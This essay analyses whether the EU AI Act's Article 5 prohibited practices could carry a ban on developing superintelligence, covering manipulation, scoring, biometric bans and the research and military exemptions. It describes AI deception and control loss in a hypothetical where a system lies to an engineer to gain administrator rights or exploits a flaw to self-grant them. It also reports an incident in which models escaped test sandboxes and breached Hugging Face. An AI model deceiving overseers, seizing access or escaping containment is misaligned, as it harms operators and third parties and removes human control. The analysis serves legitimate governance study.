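# The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices as a model for banning superintelligence development

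## The prohibited list and the call to ban superintelligence

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, calls it the first comprehensive AI law in the world. Most of the Act sets conditions under which companies and public bodies may supply and use AI, but Article 5 bans some practices outright. As of December 2026, it lists ten, ranging from social scoring to generating sexual images of people without their consent.

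A separate campaign wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. No such AI exists yet. Since October 2025, tens of thousands of people have signed a statement calling for the ban. Anyone who wants such a ban needs a legal model for it. The EU's list is an obvious candidate, because a large jurisdiction has already decided that some uses of AI are unacceptable and prohibited them in binding law, backed by fines. Whether the list suits the purpose depends on how it works in detail.

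### Four tiers of risk

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes four categories of AI systems under the Act: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk. Article 5 covers the entire unacceptable tier. High-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a medical treatment, are legal under certain conditions. Once the rules for this tier apply, makers will have to show before sale that their systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The transparency tier includes chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content. All other systems, which the Commission says are the majority, carry no additional duties.

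A system's tier depends mostly on its purpose. For example, an employer who uses AI to infer the emotions of staff breaks Article 5, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety, such as checking whether a pilot is tired. The same software could be used legally outside workplaces and schools, where emotion recognition is classed as high-risk and the organisation using it has to inform the people exposed to it.

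The AI Act's four tiers include no assessment of a system's overall capability. This is awkward for a ban on superintelligence, which is defined only by its general capability. Under the current tiers, a superintelligent system's particular use would determine its tier.

### Systems and models, providers and deployers

General capability does matter elsewhere in the Act, in a chapter on general-purpose AI models. An AI system, in the Act's sense, is roughly the product people use. It is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the large language model that produces its answers is a model. The same model might also be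 used in a coding assistant and a tool for sifting job applications, which the Act would treat as separate systems.

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and it presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The Commission's examples are models that could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or large cyberattacks, distort people's beliefs on a large scale, or escape human control. The last of these is very close to what opponents of superintelligence fear. But the Act deals with it in the chapter on models, which imposes a duty to assess and reduce the risk, while the bans are in Article 5, which applies to systems. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5, published in February 2025, confirm that the bans cover general-purpose systems such as chatbots.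 The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines do not discuss the models inside those systems.

These duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. In the Commission's example, the developer of a tool for screening CVs is a provider and a bank that uses the tool is a deployer. A company that builds a system and runs it in its own business can be both. The Act also applies to providers outside Europe if they supply the EU market. It does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

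### The ten prohibited practices

Eight of the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The full wording is long and full of qualifications, and the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reduces to roughly this:

- manipulating or deceiving people, or influencing them below the level of consciousness, so that they make decisions that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
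- exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a social or economic situation, with the same kind of harmful result;
- social scoring, meaning the rating of people over time by their behaviour or personality, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context;
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
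- building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or of CCTV footage;
- inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces for law enforcement, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

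The AI Omnibus, the first amendment of the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, added two more. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, the date given in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*:

- generating or manipulating realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent;
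- generating or manipulating child sexual abuse material, as EU criminal law defines it.

The Commission says these practices are prohibited, rather than placed in the high-risk tier, because by their nature they violate fundamental rights and EU values such as dignity, equality and democracy. The list fits this explanation fairly well. In almost every item, a person or organisation chooses to supply or use an AI system to manipulate, score, watch or sexually humiliate someone. Nothing on the list concerns AI that acts against the wishes of the people running it.

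The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, calls these prohibitions "red lines" and credits the AI Act as the first law anywhere to draw them. Other red lines for AI had come mostly from voluntary principles and company policies. The Forum also stresses that Article 5 forbids practices rather than technologies. The first point makes the list look like a useful precedent for banning superintelligence, but the second makes it look like a poor fit.

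### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Before the current campaign, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" in a 2014 book to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is more capable than that, though how much more depends on who is using the word.

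Even the campaign's main organiser, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has used more than one definition of superintelligence. The preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), drops "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". The difference hardly matters in a petition, but in a statute it could decide whether a system is legal, because a system that beats everyone at most tasks but still fails at some would meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

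The institute published the one-sentence statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

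The variety of early signatories drew much of the attention. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed too. Signatures do not always lead to action, however. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), Silicon Valley did not heed the open letter that the same institute circulated in March 2023, which asked for a six-month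 halt to AI training.

Russell, in a comment that Hardin quotes, says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and amounts to requiring adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause human extinction. That is a fair reading of the first condition but fits the second less well, because a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it. The statement also doesn't specify who would certify the consensus or how anyone would measure buy-in. Alongside it, the institute published a US poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the poll to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That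 figure seems to count everybody who did not endorse the status quo, including people with no opinion. The 64% figure is a better guide to public opinion, though it comes from the campaign's own organiser.

### Where the two subjects meet

In February 2026, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) met in Brussels with Russell and PauseAI, a non-profit that organises protests and lobbying for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called the AI Act important legislation but said that it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence. He asked the MEPs to support a pause. As ways to achieve one, he pointed to international agreements that went ahead despite American resistance and to Europe's control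 over the machines that make advanced chips.

Some of the MEPs came close to his position. Brando Benifei said that loss of control is a real threat and that "we need to deal with the risk". Saskia Bricmont saw growing political momentum for a moratorium on AI development, although she also wanted to work out a framework with the companies' chief executives. Ondřej Kolář wanted to regulate the pace of development. These remarks come from a campaign group's account of its own event, which quotes four of the Parliament's 720 members, so they are weak evidence about the Parliament as a whole. In the account, none of the four suggests that the EU should amend Article 5.

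Nobody else seems to have formally proposed putting superintelligence on the prohibited list either. Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no such proposal, but they did not cover academic work, so a paper may have floated the idea. When the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026, it had 547 responses to a public consultation, slightly more than a tenth of which asked for further prohibitions. The suggestions it names concern such things as emotion recognition in migration, addictive design, scams and degrading deepfakes. It did not itemise every response, so a request about superintelligence could be among the rest. A citizens' initiative on AI that the Commission registered on 6 October 2026 is about sovereign AI governance. On 12 November, the Parliament adopted a resolution, by 405 votes to 133, calling for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications,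 modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' report of the vote, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, mentions no ban on superintelligence.

Because there is no proposal, using the list for superintelligence can mean two different things.

One argument is that the list sets a precedent in principle, because it shows that a legislature can declare some AI unacceptable however much care is taken, and can extend that judgement later, as the EU did in 2026. Campaigners could use this argument anywhere without seeking to amend the Act. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain and the United States have drafted separate bills, though *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government considers a ban the wrong approach. The precedent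 is incomplete because the EU justified its list by violations of fundamental rights, in practices that existing AI can already carry out, whereas the case against superintelligence rests on a forecast of catastrophe from systems that nobody has built.

Calling Article 5 a model could also mean that it could carry the ban, as an eleventh item, or serve as a template for a ban elsewhere. This is a much more demanding claim, and a strong precedent does little to support it. The signatories of the statement want to stop the *development* of superintelligence, which the EU's list does not cover. Nearly every item prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and the item on live facial recognition by the police prohibits only use.

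## How the prohibitions are written: a use, an effect and a harm

Each item in Article 5 names an act of supply or use and describes what the AI system does, and some items also specify what must happen to people as a result. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator's overview of the list, an item applies only if all its conditions are met. How far the list could reach a superintelligent system therefore depends on each item's conditions, some of which have little to do with how dangerous the system is.

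### Manipulation, element by element

The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), is probably the most relevant item for very capable AI, because a system that outperforms people at nearly everything would presumably be better at persuasion too. Its text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in full, is a single long sentence with six elements.

The first requirement is that someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define all three acts broadly. Placing a system on the market includes offering access to it over the internet, and an organisation that builds a system and uses it in-house has put it into service. Use includes misuse, even if nobody could have foreseen it. An employer who uses AI to read the emotions of staff breaks the law even if the supplier's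 terms forbid that use.

The technique must be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. An image shown too briefly for the viewer to notice is subliminal. The Commission understands manipulative techniques as those that exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The legal scholar García Majado recounts in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that the Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques and that the European Parliament secured the wider wording. Her example of what the wider wording added is a chatbot that gets people to reveal their passwords.

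Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission does not read the ban as requiring a human to intend the manipulation. It is enough that the AI system itself deploys the technique (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum notes two limits. A chatbot that misleads people by making things up does not break the rule if its provider has warned them that this can happen. The ban also does not apply where the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it.

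The technique must then have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's proposal required an objective, and the legislators added the effect later. "Material distortion" comes from EU consumer law, under which an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to influence the average consumer, not that it changed what anyone did. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer is a poor standard when an AI system tailors its message to one person. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to DLA Piper's summary, the Commission's test for lawful persuasion is whether the system appeals to reason and emotions but also explains its objectives and how it works.

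The fourth element is a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, so a lie that pushes someone towards something they were going to do anyway does not meet it.

That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it, to the person who took it, to another person or to a group. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and widespread it is, how vulnerable the people affected are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The Commission gives the example of a music service that detects its listeners' moods and recommends songs to match. If the service avoids giving them too much depressing material, it causes no significant harm and is legal.

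Finally, there has to be a plausible causal link from the technique through the changed behaviour to the harm. The Commission leaves this off its list of conditions but analyses it later, and the Future of Privacy Forum counts it as a separate requirement. The Forum concludes that the threshold for the whole prohibition is high and that some of its elements are very subjective. That seems right, because an authority has to prove something about a system's methods, a person's state of mind and a harm, and then connect the three.

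### Social scoring: the consequence is what counts

Article 5(1)(c) begins with an ordinary activity and names no forbidden technique. The activity is evaluating or classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics. Banks and insurers do this every day, and the Bundesnetzagentur accepts that scoring with AI can make services safer and more efficient.

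Scoring is illegal only when the score leads to bad treatment that either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. DLA Piper takes two examples from the guidelines. In one, a tax authority uses an AI tool that picks tax returns for closer inspection based on people's social habits as well as their income. In the other, a life insurer sets premiums using spending data that it got from a bank and that has no bearing on eligibility for life insurance. A credit score could come from the same statistical method as these two scores and still be legal if it does not meet the conditions of the ban, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act then classes the system as high-risk.

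The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) applies even if one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it. It also covers private companies, whereas the Commission had originally proposed to cover only public authorities. But the ban still depends on how people are treated. A company could build a scoring system, however powerful, without breaking the ban, as long as nobody suffered the kind of treatment it prohibits because of a score.

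A superintelligence ban written this way, against AI systems that "lead to" a loss of human control, would apply only once control was lost, which is too late. The manipulation ban is a little better, because it also covers systems that are reasonably likely to cause harm.

### Live facial recognition: a ban with a permit procedure inside

Legislators can also write exceptions into a prohibition. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces, unless this is strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

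Even then, the police may use the cameras only if the country concerned has passed a law that allows it. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. The court or authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that it covers no more time, places or people than it must. In an emergency the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The police may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone solely on the system's output.

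The European Parliament wanted a ban without exceptions but did not get one. García Majado also finds it unclear why this is the only prohibition that leaves companies free to sell the system.

Article 5(1)(h) provides for someone to decide whether the conditions for an exception are met, while the Statement on Superintelligence does not. The EU law also sets a legal test, a standard of evidence and a deadline. A superintelligence ban could borrow that structure by allowing development only with prior authorisation, which would require proof of safety.

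A superintelligence ban would have to drop the emergency rule, though. The rule makes sense for the police because they can mostly reverse a wrongly started search by turning the system off and deleting the data. The people who want to ban superintelligence fear that no one could turn it off. Each exception also covers only a particular search in a particular place, while a single decision to permit the development of a superintelligence would have consequences everywhere.

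### Face scraping: close to a ban on building

Of the Act's prohibitions, Article 5(1)(e) comes nearest to banning a way of making something. It bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping", which means automatically collecting all the data a tool finds instead of looking for particular people.

Unlike the bans on manipulation and social scoring, the ban on scraping facial images to build recognition databases does not require that anyone be harmed or treated badly. A company that runs such a tool breaks the rule even if no one has yet searched the database for a face. The legislators justified the ban by citing the "feeling of mass surveillance" and the risk of gross violations of privacy. The Commission reads it broadly enough to cover temporary databases, databases with purposes besides facial recognition, and tools that respect websites' requests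 not to be scraped. The ban does not cover tools that collect pictures of specific individuals or tools that scrape voices.

This prohibition is useful for anyone drafting a superintelligence ban, because it shows the EU forbidding a method of construction without requiring that anyone be harmed first. But the ban applies to the AI tool that does the collecting. A superintelligence clause written the same way would forbid using AI systems to create a superintelligence. It would cover a laboratory that lets its AI systems design and train their successors, but not one where human engineers do that work with ordinary software. The Act's research exemption might well exempt the first laboratory too.

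### The reasons for the list, and the line below it

The legislators explained the list in recital 28, in the Act's preamble. They wrote that AI has many beneficial uses, but that people can also misuse it and that it can provide "novel and powerful tools for manipulative, exploitative and social control practices". The Commission's appeal to dignity, equality and democracy echoes this recital, where the legislators also named freedom, the rule of law, and rights such as privacy and children's rights.

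García Majado describes this as a conclusive legal presumption. The legislators judged in advance that these practices currently have no legally acceptable use, or at least none that leaves people's rights intact, so a company cannot defend one by showing that it did some good in a particular case. A ban on superintelligence would need an equally strong presumption but a different reason for it, because Recital 28 is about people misusing a tool. The Commission's guidelines list ten articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that the prohibitions protect, from data protection to the presumption of innocence, but the right to life is not among them. Legislators could easily add it, but they would be making a new argument rather than extending the existing one.

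The guidelines also explain that the same kind of system can fall in the prohibited tier or the high-risk tier below it, depending on how it is used. The use of a high-risk system becomes a prohibited practice when it meets every condition of an item in Article 5, and most systems that benefit from an exception to a prohibition count as high-risk. For example, it is illegal for the police to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. If the software supports an officer's own assessment, and that assessment is based on verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity, the system is high-risk and the police may use it under the Act's requirements.

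This interpretation is not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that authoritative interpretation is reserved for the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the guidelines themselves call for a fresh assessment in every case. They predate the two prohibitions the EU added in 2026.

### The case for banning uses

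The main advantage of prohibiting a use instead of a whole technology is that the technology's good uses stay legal. Facial recognition can help to find an abducted child or to follow people home from a demonstration. A language model that is good at changing minds could help a patient stick to a treatment or help a fraudster empty a pensioner's account. García Majado argues that more prohibition does not always protect people better, because people exercise some rights through AI, such as the freedom to make art, and AI can protect other rights through its use in healthcare or public safety.

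Uses are also fairly easy to observe. A call centre that tracks its employees' anger needs webcams or microphones, which the employees may notice. Anyone affected by a prohibited practice can complain to the authorities, who can also act on their own initiative. A capability, by contrast, may go unnoticed until somebody tests for it. Some uses on the list are harder to observe than others. Subliminal messages are designed to be hard to notice, and when a chatbot manipulates people in separate private conversations, there may be no victim who sees the whole pattern.

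The third advantage is that a ban on a use can outlast the technology it was written for. The Future of Privacy Forum infers that Article 5, because it describes practices, could also apply to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and to future forms of AI. A threshold based on today's most capable models would need regular updating.

Use-based bans can still be arbitrary in scope. García Majado wonders why the EU banned emotion recognition only at work and in education. Legislators argued that the technology is unreliable and that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. Both reasons apply at least as well to border control and policing, to which the Parliament tried and failed to extend the ban.

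Supporters of a ban on superintelligence doubt that people would decide what the system does, which the argument from good and bad uses takes for granted. If a system copied itself to servers outside its owner's control and resisted attempts to shut it down, it could do enormous damage without anyone having used it for social scoring, scraping facial images or manipulation. The owner might have been using it for something legal, such as designing drugs. A list of forbidden uses could therefore be complete and perfectly enforced and still not cover this case.

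### Red lines on uses and red lines on behaviours

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council on AI contributed, deals with this problem by separating unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours. A red line on uses limits what people may do with AI, and *AI red lines* gives the EU's rules on video surveillance as an example. A red line on behaviours limits what the AI system itself may do, whether or not a human asked for it. One such red line would forbid an AI agent to spy on people through their webcams, even if that would help it carry out a legitimate request. The Forum's other candidates include bans on AI systems copying themselves autonomously, breaking into computer systems and helping people to develop weapons of mass destruction.

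A red line on uses and a red line on behaviours can apply to the same activity. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign, gives the example of impersonation. A red line on uses forbids people to direct an AI system to impersonate someone, even if the system can do so. A red line on behaviours requires developers to build the system so that it never claims to be human, whatever users tell it.

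The difference matters for enforcement because governments usually enforce limits on human conduct by punishing violations afterwards. With machines, they can also act beforehand by requiring a developer to show that the design is safe, as regulators do with aircraft and nuclear plants. According to the OECD.AI post, prevention is essential here because fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. This is only partly persuasive, because the threat of a fine might still make a company more careful before anything goes wrong. But once a system has escaped, there may be nobody left who can collect the fine, and collecting it would not stop the system.

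Behavioural red lines also have problems, and the first is that some behaviours are hard to define. The post gives "power-seeking" as an example and suggests forbidding actions that leave an AI system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That would cover a system that gains access to a data centre by deception, but apparently also one that rents extra computing power to finish a job its user gave it. Self-replication is easier to define because an observer can identify the act of copying.

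Proving compliance is even harder. The same post concludes that developers of current large language models probably cannot show that their systems will stay within a given red line, because the models' inner workings are opaque and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. It would still require developers to prove compliance, and to redesign their systems if they cannot. Under such a rule, a behavioural red line would in practice keep any system off the market until its maker could prove it safe. Russell says the proposed superintelligence ban amounts to something similar. Unlike a capability-based prohibition, however, the rule would allow a superintelligence that provably never crossed the lines.

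The EU's list mostly sets red lines on uses, as both the Forum and the OECD.AI post say, but the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) is partly an exception. It applies when the system deploys a manipulative technique, even if no human intended it to. The Commission also makes providers responsible for not releasing systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave, or be used, in a prohibited way. This ban is therefore the one on the list most likely to apply to an AI system that acts on its own.

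### A system that talks its way into wider access

To see how good that chance is, suppose a company uses a highly capable AI system to maintain its computer network but withholds administrator rights from it. One night the system falsely tells an engineer that a backup is failing and that it needs those rights to save the data. The engineer believes the system and grants the access.

The company has clearly performed the required act, because it has put the system into service for its own purposes and is using it. This makes it both provider and deployer.

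The system's misleading of the engineer also counts as a technique, even though nobody at the company wanted it to happen. But the company could argue that the deception was incidental and that it had taken appropriate precautions, and if the authority agreed, the ban would not apply. That would trouble people worried about loss of control, because they fear that a careful company will fail to contain its system.

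If the system had made an honest case for wider access, explaining what the rights were for and how it would use them, this element would not be met. The Commission would regard that as lawful persuasion. A superintelligent system might argue well enough that it seldom needed to lie.

The lie distorted the engineer's behaviour because the false information impaired her ability to make an informed decision. Under the Act, that effect is enough whatever the system's objective was. Whether she would otherwise have decided differently depends on the evidence. That element is met if she would have refused the request had she known that the backup was fine. If staff at the company routinely approve such requests, she may have approved this one without the lie.

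The case most likely fails on harm. Wider access does not injure, distress or impoverish anyone by itself. An authority could argue that significant harm was reasonably likely to follow, but it would have to predict what the system would do with that access, and experts disagree sharply about such predictions. Its argument would be stronger if the system controlled something like a hospital's equipment, where unauthorised changes are obviously dangerous. Loss of control over the system, which is what alarms supporters of a superintelligence ban, is not among the types of harm the Commission describes.

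The lie led to the engineer's decision, but this is only half of the causal link. Any harm would come from what the system did afterwards, perhaps after weeks and many further steps. The chain is short and easy to follow in the Commission's example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to scam people, because the victim is deceived, pays and loses the money.

Article 5(1)(a) would probably not apply on the night the company lost control of the system's access. It might apply later, once the system had used that access to hurt someone or was clearly about to.

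The system might also use a software flaw to give itself administrator rights without involving the engineer. No person's behaviour would then have changed, and every element after the act itself would be missing. If the company were still testing the system and had not yet put it into service, the act would be missing too.

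## Why building a system is not covered

Article 5 applies when someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. None of its prohibitions mentions training or testing a system. Article 2, which sets the scope of the whole Act, also exempts most of the work a laboratory does before release. A ban on developing superintelligence would have to overcome both limits.

### The three acts

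Article 3, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 amendments, defines "placing on the market" as making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. A company that sells a system only in Japan has not placed it on the EU market, but it does so as soon as it offers the system in any EU country.

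Putting into service means supplying an AI system to a deployer for first use, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The intended purpose is what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition covers only systems, while the definition of placing on the market also covers models. Four of the prohibitions, including those on face scraping and emotion recognition, are narrower and apply to putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose".

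The Act does not define "use". The European Commission takes it to mean any use of a system after it has been placed on the market or put into service, which excludes use during development. On this reading, an engineer who types questions into a half-trained system is not using it in the sense of Article 5. The Bundesnetzagentur follows the same interpretation. The Court of Justice could still reject it, but the exemptions in Article 2 would protect most laboratory work.

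### What the Act exempts

Article 2(8) exempts all research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service, however large, capable or dangerous they are. The exemption applies to the entire Act, including the prohibitions in Article 5. The European Commission explains it by the Act's "market-based logic", under which the rules start to apply when a product reaches the market. Developers may, for example, experiment with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. Other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies to this work.

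The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. In the Commission's example, a town wants to try live facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. The town must comply with the Act in full unless it runs the trial under the Act's special rules for real-world tests or in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the testing of new systems.

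Another exemption, in Article 2(6), depends on purpose rather than timing. It covers systems and models, along with their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university can therefore use such a system for years. The Commission gives the example of research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli, which remains legal despite the ban on manipulation. A laboratory that also used its research system to answer customers' questions would lose the exemption, because research would no longer be the system's sole purpose.

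The exemption for military, defence and national security purposes also depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. It covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency, but not an army that uses its system for humanitarian work. A system built for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although the Commission says this should not prevent the armed forces from using it for defence. A government that wanted superintelligence purely for military advantage could build it without the Act applying at any stage. In practice, it might struggle to use the system "exclusively" for exempt purposes, as the Act requires, because a system that can do nearly everything would be useful to every other ministry too.

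The Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5.

### When a laboratory uses its own system

An AI company could keep its best system to itself instead of selling it, and use it to write code, run experiments and help design a successor. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect the danger to arise this way, and the Act is least clear about this kind of internal use.

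The prohibitions clearly cover some internal use. The European Commission gives the example of a public authority that builds a scoring system in-house and then uses it to predict fraud among people who claim household allowances.

The Commission's general description of putting into service includes "in-house development and deployment". The Future of Privacy Forum calls this a significant extension, because the Act's definition mentions only supply and own use. It also points out that in-house development now seems to be covered by the Act according to the guidelines but excluded by Article 2(8), and asks for clarification. The contradiction mostly disappears if the phrase means developing a system and then deploying it, as the public authority does in the example. That seems the better reading, since the exemption for development would otherwise exempt almost nothing.

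It is unclear how the Act applies when a company uses an AI system internally to help develop its successor. The company could argue that this is research and development, which Article 2(8) exempts. But that exemption covers work on a system that has not yet entered service. The successor fits this description, while the system doing the work may not if hundreds of employees already rely on it every day. The company could then argue under Article 2(6) that the system serves only scientific research and development. Article 3 does not define "scientific", and the Commission's one example is a study of human behaviour, so it is uncertain whether commercial work on a better product qualifies. The company might also claim that an internal prototype has no "intended purpose" because nobody has written instructions or sales materials for it. That argument is weak if the company has technical documentation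 saying what the system is for.

Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, addresses internal use of general-purpose models. It says that the duties on these models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. The recital concerns those duties, not the prohibitions, and recitals only guide interpretation. It is also unclear how it would apply to a model that designs its successor. The work is internal, but it could well be essential to a product if the company plans to sell the successor.

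No enforcement practice exists to resolve these questions. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026, a year after the prohibitions began to apply, that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5.

### One project, from training to release

Suppose the EU adds an eleventh item to Article 5 to forbid placing a superintelligent AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and leaves the rest of the Act unchanged. A company in Munich then sets out to build one.

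During the first months, while a company is training a model, Article 5 cannot apply because training is development. This is true even if the company has publicly announced that it is trying to build a superintelligence.

Its engineers then test the system on isolated computers and find that it outperforms people at almost everything. Article 5 still does not apply, so the company has built what the new item was supposed to prevent without breaking the law. It could break the law if it tested the system on the public, for instance by releasing it on social media to see how many people's minds it could change. This would probably be testing in real-world conditions, and the existing ban on manipulation might apply as well as the new item.

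The company then has the system design its successor. Article 5 might apply if a court regarded this as the company's own use of the system rather than as exempt research. Even then, the ten existing prohibitions would help little, because a system that writes code and runs experiments is not scoring anyone or reading their emotions. The manipulation ban would matter only if the system harmfully manipulated or deceived someone.

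Finally, the company sells access to customers in the EU, and Article 5 now clearly applies to both the company and any business that uses the system. By then the system has existed for months, perhaps years, and may already have built a more capable system.

If the company were in California, training and testing would be even further outside the Act's scope, since the company would be doing nothing in the EU. Internal research would not count as "own use in the Union" either. A regulator's one option would be Article 2(1), which extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. The regulator could try this if the company's Dublin office ran software that the system had written. But the exemption for scientific research also covers a system's output, so the dispute over whether the company's work is scientific would arise again.

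If the Californian company released the system to Europeans, it would face the same consequences as the one in Munich. It could also withhold the system from Europeans, in which case it would never place it on the EU market. This is a reasonable outcome for a tool that reads employees' emotions, because the tool can't harm employees in Munich if nobody uses it there. But a superintelligence that escaped its owner's control in California could still harm them.

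### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI systems harmed an outside company during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of its models escaped their isolated test environments during internal cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

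No human directed the attack, in which the models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also gained access to an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

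Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its models to the attack the next day. OpenAI might have acted sooner. A team there had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

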